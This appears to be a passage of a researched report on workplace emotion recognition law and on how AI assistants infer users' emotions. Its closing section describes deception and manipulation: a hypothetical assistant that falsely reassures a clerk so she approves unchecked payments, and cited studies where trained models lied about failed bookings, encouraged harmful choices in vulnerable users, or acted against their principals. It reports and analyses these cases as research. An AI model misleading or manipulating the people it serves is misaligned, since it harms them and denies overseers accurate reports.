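| Emotion inferred from messages | Not covered, on the Commission's reading | Allowed with a legal basis and safeguards | Banned |
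| Who enforces it | Market surveillance authority | Data protection authority | Data protection authority |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €20 million or 4% | €20 million or 4% |

The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, whether or not it was inferred from biometric data. Suppose a courier writes to his platform's support desk that he can't face another night shift, and software adds "demoralised" to his profile. The AI Act's ban would not apply, because the software used only his words, but the directive would forbid the label. The directive also forbids platforms to process data from workers' private conversations, one of the most likely sources of such labels.

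Workers' consent would not exempt the platform either, because Article 7 makes no exception for those who agree. According to the directive's preamble, people who work through platforms often have no free choice about consenting.

The article also has no exception for safety. A ride-hailing company that uses a camera to detect drowsy drivers complies with the AI Act, which treats fatigue as a physical state. Under the directive, the company would have to argue that drowsiness is not a "psychological state" either. That argument is reasonable, but it would be much weaker if the camera detected stress or road rage, even though an enraged driver is also dangerous.

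The rule is also narrow because it protects only people whose work a digital platform organises. It does not cover an agent in an ordinary call centre, even if software allocates her calls and scores her chats much as an app manages its couriers. The AI Act allows national governments to give such workers similar protection, and the directive's wording would be an obvious model.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so a courier cannot enforce the rule directly against a private platform in a country that missed the deadline. Until that country passes its law, he has to rely on the GDPR and, if the platform analyses his face or voice, on the AI Act.

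## California's ban and other rules outside the EU

California's ban on emotion recognition at work appears to cover emotions inferred from written messages, which the EU ban does not cover under the Commission's interpretation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883), on 30 September 2026. He signed three other laws on AI at work the same day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of them, SB 947, stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, so it could also limit how they use emotion scores.

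AB 1883 adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the state's Labor Code. The text gives no starting date, but HR Dive, a trade publication, notes that new California laws typically take effect on 1 January of the following year, in this case 2027. No court has interpreted the law yet.

### What the law forbids

Section 1581 forbids employers to use a "workplace surveillance tool" with AI on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system.

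An employer is anyone who employs a person or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly or through an agent. The definition has no minimum size and includes state and local government, public universities, labour contractors and the companies that hire through them. The ban protects only employees. Some people whom companies call contractors will count as employees, because California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows otherwise. Job applicants probably do not count, since nobody employs them yet. A company in California could therefore score candidates' faces in video interviews, which the EU bans.

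A workplace surveillance tool is any system that collects, or helps to collect, employees' data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviours by means other than a person's direct observation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg calls the key definitions broad. Cameras, time-tracking software and key cards qualify, but they remain legal unless the employer uses them with AI for one of the two forbidden purposes.

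The law does not define "emotional state", so California judges will have to decide whether "stressed" or "disengaged" describes an emotion. The EU Act's preamble, by contrast, lists examples and excludes fatigue. Because California's ban covers predictions, it should apply to software that forecasts burnout as well as software that detects a current bad mood. The ban does not mention intentions, so it probably does not cover a system that predicts who will resign without estimating how anyone feels.

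The wording also leaves it unclear whether the ban covers customers' emotions. The employer has to use the tool "on employees", but the emotional state can be that of any "individual". A literal reading would ban software that records an agent's calls and labels the caller angry, because it collects an employee's communications and infers an individual's emotions. The Legislature's examples were about workers' emotions, and a court would probably limit the ban to those.

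The ban on neural data applies even if nobody infers an emotion from the data. Sweat sensors are a difficult case because the definition of neural data includes the peripheral nervous system, which controls the sweat glands. But the definition also excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, and a wristband measures the skin rather than the nerves.

### Emotions inferred from messages

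The ban seems to apply to an employer that uses AI to scan Slack messages for frustration, because the scanner collects employees' "communications" and frustration is an emotional state. The bill's history supports this reading. According to an analysis by the Assembly's labour committee, the March draft defined emotion recognition technology by its use of "biometric data and physical state", such as facial expressions, vocal intonation and heart rate. In April the bill's author, Assembly member Isaac Bryan, deleted that definition and wrote a ban on inferences about emotional state that does not specify their source.

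Some reports describe the law as if it were still limited to biometric data. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a ban on predicting workers' emotional state from their biometric data, but section 1581 has no such condition.

An employer could still argue that the ban covers only biometric data. The Assembly's last analysis of the bill described emotion recognition using faces, heart rate, skin conductance and tone of voice, and gave no example involving text. But courts usually turn to such documents only if the wording is unclear, and "communications" is fairly clear. A harder case is an email program that warns an employee when a colleague sounds annoyed. The ban's literal wording covers it, although the employer is hardly monitoring anyone.

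### Safety and defence

Section 1581 lets employers use a surveillance tool for safety, "or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. The more natural reading is that employers may use tools that infer emotions for safety but not for any other purpose. On a stricter reading, they may not use such tools even for safety, and the clause merely confirms that they can keep their ordinary cameras.

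The bill's drafting history supports the natural meaning. Until July, the bill allowed safety tools only if their AI made no inferences from a worker's emotions or neural data. The Senate then deleted that condition. The SmartCap, a band that measures miners' brainwaves to detect fatigue, would have been illegal under the earlier draft and is probably legal now.

If safety is a full exception, it is much looser than the EU's. The law does not define safety, require the employer to show that nothing less intrusive would work, or stop the employer from using the results in a performance review. A company could say that it monitors staff for anger to prevent violence, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real purpose.

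Section 1583 exempts some work on aircraft, national security, defence and space, but only where a federal law, regulation or binding contract covers the work and the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with it. A defence manufacturer could not rely on the exemption to analyse the voices of its payroll staff.

### What the legislators cut

Bryan's 2025 bill on workplace surveillance, which would also have banned emotion recognition, died in committee. AB 1883 passed, but only after the Senate removed most of it. The table is based on the dated versions on CalMatters.

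| Version (2026) | Main change |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Bans tools that incorporate emotion, facial or gait recognition, or that collect neural data, with an exception for using faces to unlock devices and doors |
| 13 April | Bans most of these by use instead of by technology, and drops the biometric definition of emotion recognition |
| 18 May | Limits the rule on facial recognition to inferences for firing and discipline, and adds the federal exemption |
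| 2 July | Drops facial recognition, gait, protected characteristics and protected activities such as union organising |
| 13 August | Drops workers' right to sue and the protection of independent contractors |
| 21 August | Bans tools used "for" inferring emotion, instead of tools "capable of" it, and makes enforcement optional for the Labor Commissioner |

The July cut matters most for unions. Supporters of AB 1883 had pointed to Perceptyx, a staff-survey company that said it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to organise. AB 1883 no longer covers such an index unless the index depends on inferring how individual workers feel.

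The change on 21 August is less visible but may matter more as software improves. It narrowed the ban from tools capable of recognising emotion to tools the employer uses for that purpose. Most large language models can infer emotion from text, so the broader wording would have covered nearly every general-purpose assistant that also logs what employees type. The Assembly's final analysis still describes a ban on tools "capable of" recognising emotion.

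### Supporters and opponents

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that emotion recognition software may miss cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive". Research on the accuracy of emotion labels supports this argument. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wrote that what people silently think and how they feel on a given day are the substance of privacy, and that workers sell their services, not themselves. This objection would hold even if the labels were accurate.

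Oakland Privacy also explained why California's existing privacy law was not enough. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets workers see, correct and delete data their employer holds on them, but it covers only for-profit companies above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of $25 million. AB 1883 protects employees of small firms and public bodies too.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a blanket ban would catch legitimate tools. An April analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee reproduces their list, which includes systems that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving and inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The final text deals with most of these, since detecting a shout is not inferring an emotion and a driver-monitoring system can probably rely on the safety clause. The objection is strongest for software that flags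 rude calls, because a vendor may detect them by estimating the agent's anger. The vendor could instead flag insults and interruptions directly, which would also give the agent something specific to dispute.

The definition of a surveillance tool is broad enough to include badges, security cameras and Microsoft Teams, as counties and cities complained, but employers break the law only if they use such a tool for a forbidden purpose. Fresno County also objected to lawsuits by employees and penalties of $500 per employee, but legislators removed both provisions before the Assembly's last vote, which was 56 to 8.

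### Penalties

An employer who breaks the law may have to pay a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a call centre illegally analyses 200 agents' voices on each of 20 working days. The maximum penalty is $500 if a court treats all use of the software as one violation, $100,000 if each agent counts as a violation, and $2 million if each agent counts separately on each day. An earlier draft set the penalty "per employee for each violation", and an employer could argue that deleting those words was meant to rule out the higher figures.

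The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the ban. They can ask a court to order an employer to stop using the tool and to pay punitive damages, which may deter a large company more than the penalty. But the prosecutors' general power to enforce the Labor Code expires on 1 January 2029 unless legislators renew it. The Commissioner mainly deals with unpaid wages, and the Senate's budget staff estimated that the new work would cost about $2.5 million a year.

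It is unclear whether employees can sue. The Senate removed their right to claim damages, but section 1582 still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty. A separate state law, the Private Attorneys General Act, lets workers sue on the state's behalf for penalties under the Labor Code, which now includes AB 1883. Employees' lawyers will probably rely on that Act, and employers will probably argue that the Legislature deliberately left enforcement to officials.

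The table compares the ban with the EU's, using the Commission's interpretation of the latter.

| | EU AI Act | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the inference | Face, voice, body, typing rhythm | Any employee data, apparently including messages |
| People it protects | Employees, contractors, job applicants, students | Employees |
| Who must comply | Vendors and employers | Employers |
| Exceptions | Medical and safety reasons, read narrowly | Safety, and some federally required aviation and defence work |
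| Neural data | Banned as a source for inferring emotions | AI tools may not collect it for any purpose except, probably, safety |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500 per violation, plus any damages |

Vendors can still sell emotion recognition software in California without breaking this law, but their customers carry the legal risk. An employer that relied on a vendor's assurance that a "sentiment" product was legal could have to pay the full penalty, unless its contract makes the vendor share the cost.

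### The rest of the United States

No US federal law bans emotion recognition at work. The 1988 federal law on lie detectors covers voice stress analysers and similar devices that an employer uses to judge honesty. It might apply to software that labels a voice "deceptive", but not to software that labels it "sad". Massachusetts has its own lie detector law. In 2024 a federal judge allowed an applicant, Brendan Baker, to proceed with a claim that the pharmacy chain CVS had broken that law. He alleged that software had analysed his expressions in a recorded interview to judge qualities such as integrity. The judge did not decide whether the software was a lie detector.

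Illinois has older laws on biometric data and video interviews. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 depending on how culpable the company was. Because the Act regulates the scan rather than the emotion label, it does not cover inference from text. The Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to tell applicants that AI may analyse their recording, explain how it works and get their consent. Maryland requires a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. These laws cover job applicants, whom AB 1883 seems to omit, but someone who needs the job is unlikely to refuse consent.

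California and Colorado have also added neural data to their privacy laws. Horiuchi points out that Colorado's rule covers only data used or intended for identification. A headset that tracked an employee's mood without identifying her could therefore fall outside it.

Legislators in New York and Massachusetts have introduced bills that would stop employers from monitoring staff with emotion recognition. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring at work. That is an exaggeration, given the Illinois laws, but most of the older rules require notice or consent and leave the practice legal.

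### The United Kingdom and Chile

Britain has no specific ban, but employers there must comply with data protection law that still closely follows the GDPR. In October 2022 the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations against emotion analysis. Stephen Bonner, then its deputy commissioner, said that such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and that the ICO had not seen one that satisfied data protection law.

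The warning did not make emotion recognition illegal, but a later case suggests how the ICO might treat an employer who used it. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, because cards or fobs would have worked. An employer would find it harder to prove that it needs to scan faces for mood than for attendance.

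Since 2021, Chile's constitution has required legislation to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, the country's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Emotiv also markets its products to employers as a way to understand a worker's mental state. The constitutional provision does not cover emotions inferred from a face or a message.

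### Regulating the inference instead of the source

Horiuchi's paper of August 2026 proposes a single threshold test for all of these cases. An output such as a score, label or alert meets the test if technology produces or shapes it, somebody treats it as evidence of how a person thinks or feels, and it can be linked to that person. A vendor can't avoid the test by calling the output "engagement", and the test covers outputs derived from brain signals and emails alike.

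Horiuchi's paper builds on UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UNESCO asks governments to apply the same ethical principles to neural and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states, and to consider treating both as sensitive. It also recommends rules that get stricter as the risk rises. The recommendation is not binding, and it does not specify who would have which duties or what remedy a worker would have. Horiuchi's scheme is an attempt to specify both.

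Practices that meet the test carry one of three levels of duty or, in the worst cases, are presumed to be prohibited. Suppose an employer openly uses software that labels agents "irritated" based on their chats, and the labels count towards promotion. This use belongs at the highest level of duty because it affects a major employment decision. The employer would have to test the software for that use, tell the agents how the labels affect promotion, and give a human reviewer real authority to depart from them. A works council or regulator would also have to be able to look for patterns across the workforce.

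If the software instead labels an agent "depressed" and the employer secretly uses the label to decide whom to dismiss, the practice is presumptively prohibited, because Horiuchi treats mental health as a core attribute and the scheme prohibits covert inference of core attributes for major decisions. The same applies if the employer is open about the software but the agent can't refuse it without serious disadvantage, as often happens at work. A momentary reaction such as irritation is not a core attribute, so the scheme is more lenient than the EU ban or AB 1883 on many everyday labels, although it would leave stricter laws in place.

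Critics can object, with some force, that a rule this broad would regulate ordinary communication. Horiuchi excludes one person's unaided impression of another, next-word prediction, personalisation based on what someone has expressly chosen, and the mere technical ability to infer emotion. But even a passing output can count if it guides an immediate action, so the email program that flags annoyed colleagues would probably meet the test. The lowest level of duty includes giving notice, and it is hard to see how the program could usefully notify everyone who writes to its user.

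Another objection is that regulation would lend credibility to weak outputs. Once a law has a category for "mental-state inferences", employers may treat a guess about someone's mood as a legally recognised fact. Horiuchi replies that coverage makes an output neither valid nor admissible, and describes the rule as "a duty to justify or exclude". That is a good answer in a courtroom, where a judge can throw out a poor score, but a weaker one in an office, where a vendor could advertise that its product had passed the required tests and a manager might conclude that its scores were right. A ban avoids this problem because it does not certify any product.

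Horiuchi thinks the most serious alternative is to regulate only harmful acts, such as covert manipulation or unfair dismissal, with no separate category for inferences. Horiuchi objects that a label can circulate before anyone acts on it. A call-centre agent's "hostile" score might pass to a recruitment agency and then to her next employer, and a rule that applied only at dismissal would come too late to stop the transfer. Horiuchi acknowledges that the levels and thresholds are provisional, and there is no evidence yet on how a regulator would manage with seven questions and terms such as "substantial disadvantage".

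## How AI assistants represent a user's emotional state

An AI assistant's language model picks up the ability to register a user's emotions while it learns to predict text.

### Why a text predictor represents emotion

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. What people write next depends partly on how they feel. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a research summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. If a complaint opens with "This is the third time I have written to you," a model that represents the writer's anger will predict the rest better, because it will give "I want a refund" a higher probability and "Thanks for your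 help" a lower one. Training strengthens whatever improves the model's predictions, so it can produce representations of emotion that no developer asked for.

In the second stage, developers train the model to write the replies of a helpful assistant, and the representations from the first stage remain available. Anthropic thinks that, by the same logic, the model probably represents many other human states.

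### Emotion directions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They listed 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 paragraph-long stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the long list of numbers that the network computes for each token. They averaged the lists over each story, starting at the 50th token because the emotion might not be apparent before then, and averaged again over all the stories for that emotion. Finally, they subtracted the average across all the emotions:

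$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}$$

Here $\bar{a}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, $\bar{a}$ is the average for all 171, and $v_e$ is the direction for that emotion. Suppose a network used only two numbers per token and the researchers studied only anger and calm. If the angry stories averaged (5, 2) and the calm ones (1, 2), the overall average would be (3, 2) and the direction for anger would be (2, 0). The second number is zero because it does not distinguish the two emotions. The team also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

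To take a reading on new text, the researchers measured how closely the activations at a token line up with each direction. They checked the readings in several ways:

- Across a large collection of other documents, each direction responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion.
- The directions also responded to emotions that a message only implied. A user whose dog had died that morning produced a high reading for "sad".
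- In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" rose and "calm" fell, although the words were nearly identical.
- The two main axes along which the directions differed matched human ratings of valence (a correlation of 0.81) and arousal (0.66).

Adding an emotion's direction to the activations while the model was writing also made its text express that emotion. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

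Other language models have a similar structure. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, derived emotion directions from artificial sentences for three families of open models, and found that these directions carried over to human writing as varied as English Reddit comments, German plays and Hindi short stories. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that Gemma and Mistral models arrange emotions by valence and arousal, much as psychologists do. Despite this orderly structure, when these small models chose from 28 labels for a Reddit comment, they matched the annotators only about 19 and 14 per cent of the time.

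### The user's emotion and the assistant's tone

A reading taken during a conversation could reflect the user's emotion or the tone of the model's upcoming reply. These are often similar, since a good reply to happy news is usually cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages for which they expected the two to differ. In one, the user said that AI systems made them nervous. In another, the user mentioned weeks of sharp chest pains but was sure they were nothing.

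The researchers compared emotion readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the last token before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11, so the model can separate the emotion in the user's message from its own planned tone. The researchers chose messages that would make the two differ, however, so this result doesn't show how different they are in ordinary conversations. The reading just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the tone of the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for the reading at the end of the user's message. The reading for "loving" rose before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed.

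Even a reading taken on the user's own words does not always reflect the user's feelings. In another version of the Tylenol message, the user felt "really great" after taking 8,000 milligrams and wanted more. The reading for "terrified" rose anyway while the model was processing the message. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

The readings also reflect only the emotion that matters for the current passage, and do not by themselves track one person's emotions through a conversation. The researchers looked for a lasting signal by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not trust it.

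The model may not need a lasting signal of emotion, because it can use earlier text. In passages about two people with different emotions, the signal for each person's emotion reappeared when the text mentioned that person again. These methods therefore do not provide a running record of a user's mood, but the model can recover the information it needs from the conversation if the relevant text is still available.

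### Accuracy on text

Studies of how well general models infer emotion use different standards for the right answer, and the models do best when that answer comes from a test or from outside observers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the human participants in the tests' original studies. These scores show that the models have a lot of knowledge about how emotions usually work, but the questions were not about real people's feelings.

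*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to rate the emotion in 450 statements from real therapy sessions. The model's agreement with six human raters averaged 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was higher for anger than for sadness. The raters were outsiders, so the study does not show whether the clients would have agreed.

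*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI models and human strangers identified the emotions of people who wrote social media posts. The 123 writers marked which of 28 labels applied to each of 729 posts, and five models from 2024 and several strangers then labelled the same posts. Measured against the writers' labels, the models had an F1 score of 0.40. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and other strangers scored 0.28.

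The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions, with a recall of 0.50 compared with 0.29 and 0.24 for the two groups of strangers. They were hardly more precise. Their average precision was 0.38, so for a typical emotion, the writers had not chosen that label for most of the posts the models gave it to. The writers marked what each post expressed, which may not be everything they felt.

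El-Tawil and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, transcripts of the MuSE monologues, whose speakers had rated their own feelings. The model's ratings had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) with the speakers' of 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal. Human annotators' averaged ratings had a CCC of 0.35 with the speakers' for valence and showed no agreement for arousal. A model that reads only the words can therefore match strangers at inferring whether someone feels good or bad, though neither does so very accurately.

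The model's CCC for valence was 0.8 on the monologues that seemed to matter most to the speaker and near zero on those that seemed to matter least. The exact gap is uncertain because the same model estimated how much each monologue mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those estimates by hand. But the pattern is plausible, since people tend to express their feelings more clearly when they talk about something important to them.

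### Accuracy on voice

Models that process sound directly could use tone of voice as well as words, but tests so far suggest that many make little use of it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, played models recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with different emotions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the intended emotion 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds it scored 15.7 per cent, barely above guessing.

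*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right in 50.3 per cent of 1,000 two-way choices that depended on emotion in the voice. In a related test, when given a transcript with the correct emotions written in, it was right 84 to 93 per cent of the time. GPT-4o could use the emotions once they were written down, so its difficulty seems to be detecting them from sound.

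Newer models do better at some tasks. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested a range of audio models for the vendor Hume AI. The best model picked the annotators' label from a list of 48 for 22.7 per cent of clips. But when asked which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 88.5 per cent of the time. Part of the gap arises because the list is long and many of its labels are close in meaning.

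The same study tested 15 voice agents in situations where a user's tone changed the meaning of their words. Each agent replied once to a recording and once to a transcript, and people rated the replies. Four agents got higher ratings with the recording on the nine natural scenarios, and ten agents did so on the ten scripted scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scored 0.17 points higher with the recording in both sets, on a five-point scale. It does seem to use tone, but employees can't assume that every voice assistant does.

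Targeted training seems to help models judge how well a spoken reply suits the speaker's emotional state. In *EmoS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's audio version reached 52.6 per cent accuracy on this task, while a model they trained for it reached 83.8 per cent. The gap suggests that general models could improve a good deal with similar training, though most of the speech was synthetic, which may make emotions easier to detect.

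### Ordinary benefits

Much of an assistant's usefulness depends on inferring how the user feels. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says that everything is terrible, and the direction for "loving" is active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. Another user played down chest pains, but Claude took the symptoms seriously, because copying the user's relaxed tone would have been dangerous.

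At work the benefits are usually smaller. If an employee writes "I still don't get it" for the third time, a good assistant stops repeating the same definition and works through an example. A voice assistant about to cancel an order could check again if the employee says "yes" but sounds hesitant. In both cases the assistant can use the inference within a few seconds, and nobody needs to keep it.

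### From passing readings to a profile

Some assistants save notes about a user or search earlier conversations, so an inference about the user's mood can outlast the conversation that produced it. Suppose an employee asks for help with a spreadsheet on a bad day, and the assistant saves the note "gets anxious about deadlines". The note presents a temporary mood as a lasting trait and omits that the employee was having a bad day.

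Such a note could also affect later inferences. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two messages about a couple's anniversary party that differed only in whether things had been "really hard" or "really good" lately. The later stages of the network kept this difference while processing the identical sentence about the party, and the reading for "happy" just before the reply was much lower in the "hard" version. Similarly, a saved note about anxiety would probably change how the assistant interprets an ordinary message, and the assistant might then save a second note that seems to confirm the first.

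Memory could also make the inferences more accurate. Models are much better at comparing two clips than at naming the emotion in one, so an assistant with old recordings of an employee might notice that she sounds more tense than she did last month. The voice tests did not cover this, and in the tests against people's own reports, the model received only one post or monologue at a time. How well an assistant could track someone's emotional state from months of messages is therefore unknown.

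Giving an AI assistant access to work email would extend emotional profiling to people who never use the assistant. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company, and its internal direction for "desperate" became active as it read an executive's pleading message to another employee. A model that summarises a mailbox probably processes the emotion in every message in this way. An employer could ask the assistant who on the team sounds unhappy, without buying emotion recognition software. Whether that is legal depends on the jurisdiction, since the European Commission interprets the EU's ban as not covering text, while California's ban appears to cover it.

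If El-Tawil and colleagues' result holds for email, the assistant's answer would be most accurate about the messages that matter most to their writers, such as one about a divorce or a sick child, and little better than a guess about routine ones. The assistant would present both kinds of inference to the employer with equal confidence.

An assistant can often provide the benefit without recording the emotion. For the employee who kept asking for the same explanation, the note "prefers worked examples" would be at least as useful next time as "gets frustrated easily", and her manager would learn much less about her from it.

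## Whether an assistant could use a person's emotions against them

An assistant that notices when a user is confused can slow down and explain. It could also notice when she is about to overrule it and talk her out of doing so.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks her company's assistant to prepare the month's supplier payments by five o'clock. Shortly before five she types, "Hmm, that total looks high." The assistant has not checked three of the invoices, and if it tells her this, she will probably stop the payments. Instead it replies that she has a good eye but the total is only high because of quarter-end orders, and she approves the payments.

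For this to be a case of an assistant using her emotion against her, five things have to be true:

1. The assistant registers her hesitation.
2. It infers from the hesitation that she may stop the payments.
3. It has an aim, such as finishing by five, that conflicts with hers, which is to pay the right amounts.
4. It picks the reply for its effect on what she does next.
5. The reply works, and she approves payments that she would otherwise have stopped.

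An "aim" here means only that the system's choices regularly lead towards some result, whether or not it wants anything. The clerk could also come to the same harm in simpler ways. An assistant that habitually made up explanations would mislead her just as badly, and if she typed "stop", it would know what she intended without reading her mood. Reading her emotions would mainly let the assistant respond to a doubt before she turned it into an instruction.

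### Registering the hesitation

Sofroniew and colleagues found good evidence that Claude represents emotions that a message only implies. The readings are often wrong about what the writer feels, but these errors protect users less than they might seem to. An employer who acts on a false label may have to defend the decision, whereas an assistant loses nothing by soothing a user who had no doubts. The assistant could therefore gain from using the readings even if most of them were wrong.

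Findings about a model's own emotion-like states are separate from evidence that it can read a user's emotions. If strengthening an internal direction such as "desperate" made an assistant cut corners, that would help explain why it might mislead the clerk. It would not be evidence that the assistant had read her emotions correctly, and the risk would remain even if it misread every user.

### From hesitation to intention

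In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to explain and predict what people do from their beliefs, wishes and intentions. In the story used for the classic test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who says that Sally will look for it in the basket has taken her false belief into account.

Language models often do as well as people on such stories, but they have also failed after small changes to the wording. Critics suspect that the models match patterns, since a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without any idea of what Sally believes. However, *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes studies that trained simple classifiers to read characters' beliefs from a model's internal activations. Altering the activations along the directions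 these classifiers found changed the model's answers, which is hard to explain if the model responds only to surface wording.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, replaced the story with a game. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target does not know all the proposals' effects. If it learns two particular facts, it switches to the persuader's choice, but if it learns everything, it prefers another proposal. The persuader therefore needs to know what the target knows and values so that it can disclose some facts and hold back others. The researchers showed the persuader this information in half the games and hid it in the rest.

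The researchers first used a computer program as the target, which responded only to relevant facts. When the information was hidden, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 6 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while human persuaders succeeded 29 per cent of the time. When the information was shown, o3 succeeded 65 per cent of the time and humans 22 per cent. The model asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts. The researchers concluded that it lacked the human habit of working out someone's state of mind and planning around it, although they accept that weak planning or memory could produce the same scores.

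The researchers then used real people as targets, who chose according to their own preferences, and the gap between o3 and human persuaders closed. When information about the targets was hidden, o3 persuaded 43 per cent of them and human persuaders 37 per cent. o3 hardly asked any questions. When the information was shown, o3 persuaded 94 per cent, but in only 18 games. So a model can persuade people without a good theory of mind, mostly by supplying a lot of arguments. Information about the person may also help it, which matters if an assistant keeps notes on its users. However, the improvement for o3 was not significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

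o3 dates from April 2025. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested newer models on two games of anticipation. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player's expectations. Over 150 rounds GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. The three older models earned less. Telling them to predict the employer's move first helped all three, but only GPT-4.1 then matched the humans. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 beat the human players.

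Anticipating an inspector is close to the skill the clerk has reason to worry about. But neither game involved emotions, and the opponents were algorithms with regular habits, so the games do not show whether GPT-5 was modelling a mind or a sequence of moves. In the clerk's case this question may not matter much, because "people who question a total often stop the payment" is a pattern any model could pick up. Understanding would matter more in an unusual situation with no familiar pattern to match.

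### Where a conflicting aim could come from

Training can produce a conflicting aim that nobody intended. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One version helped users book travel with a tool that returned errors. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

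In another version, users talked about personal problems, such as the temptation to use drugs. Only 2 per cent of them rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful choice. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful choices and gave the other users sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no problem. Attempts to fix the training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

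This study is unusually relevant because nobody told the model to deceive anyone. However, another language model played the users, and it is unclear whether real people give ratings this way. The cues were also fairly obvious, since the researchers had written some users as gullible.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations, models from several leading developers sometimes acted against the instructions of the people they worked for.

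It is harder to show that a system chose a misleading reply because it would serve an aim. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the person as a way to advance that objective, and that it selected the reply on that basis. The clerk could not tell from the wording alone whether the assistant's remark about quarter-end orders met this standard or was an ordinary fabrication. One test would be to remove the deadline and see whether the false reassurance disappears. When Williams and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning, some of it looked like deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded.

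### How far replies change what people do

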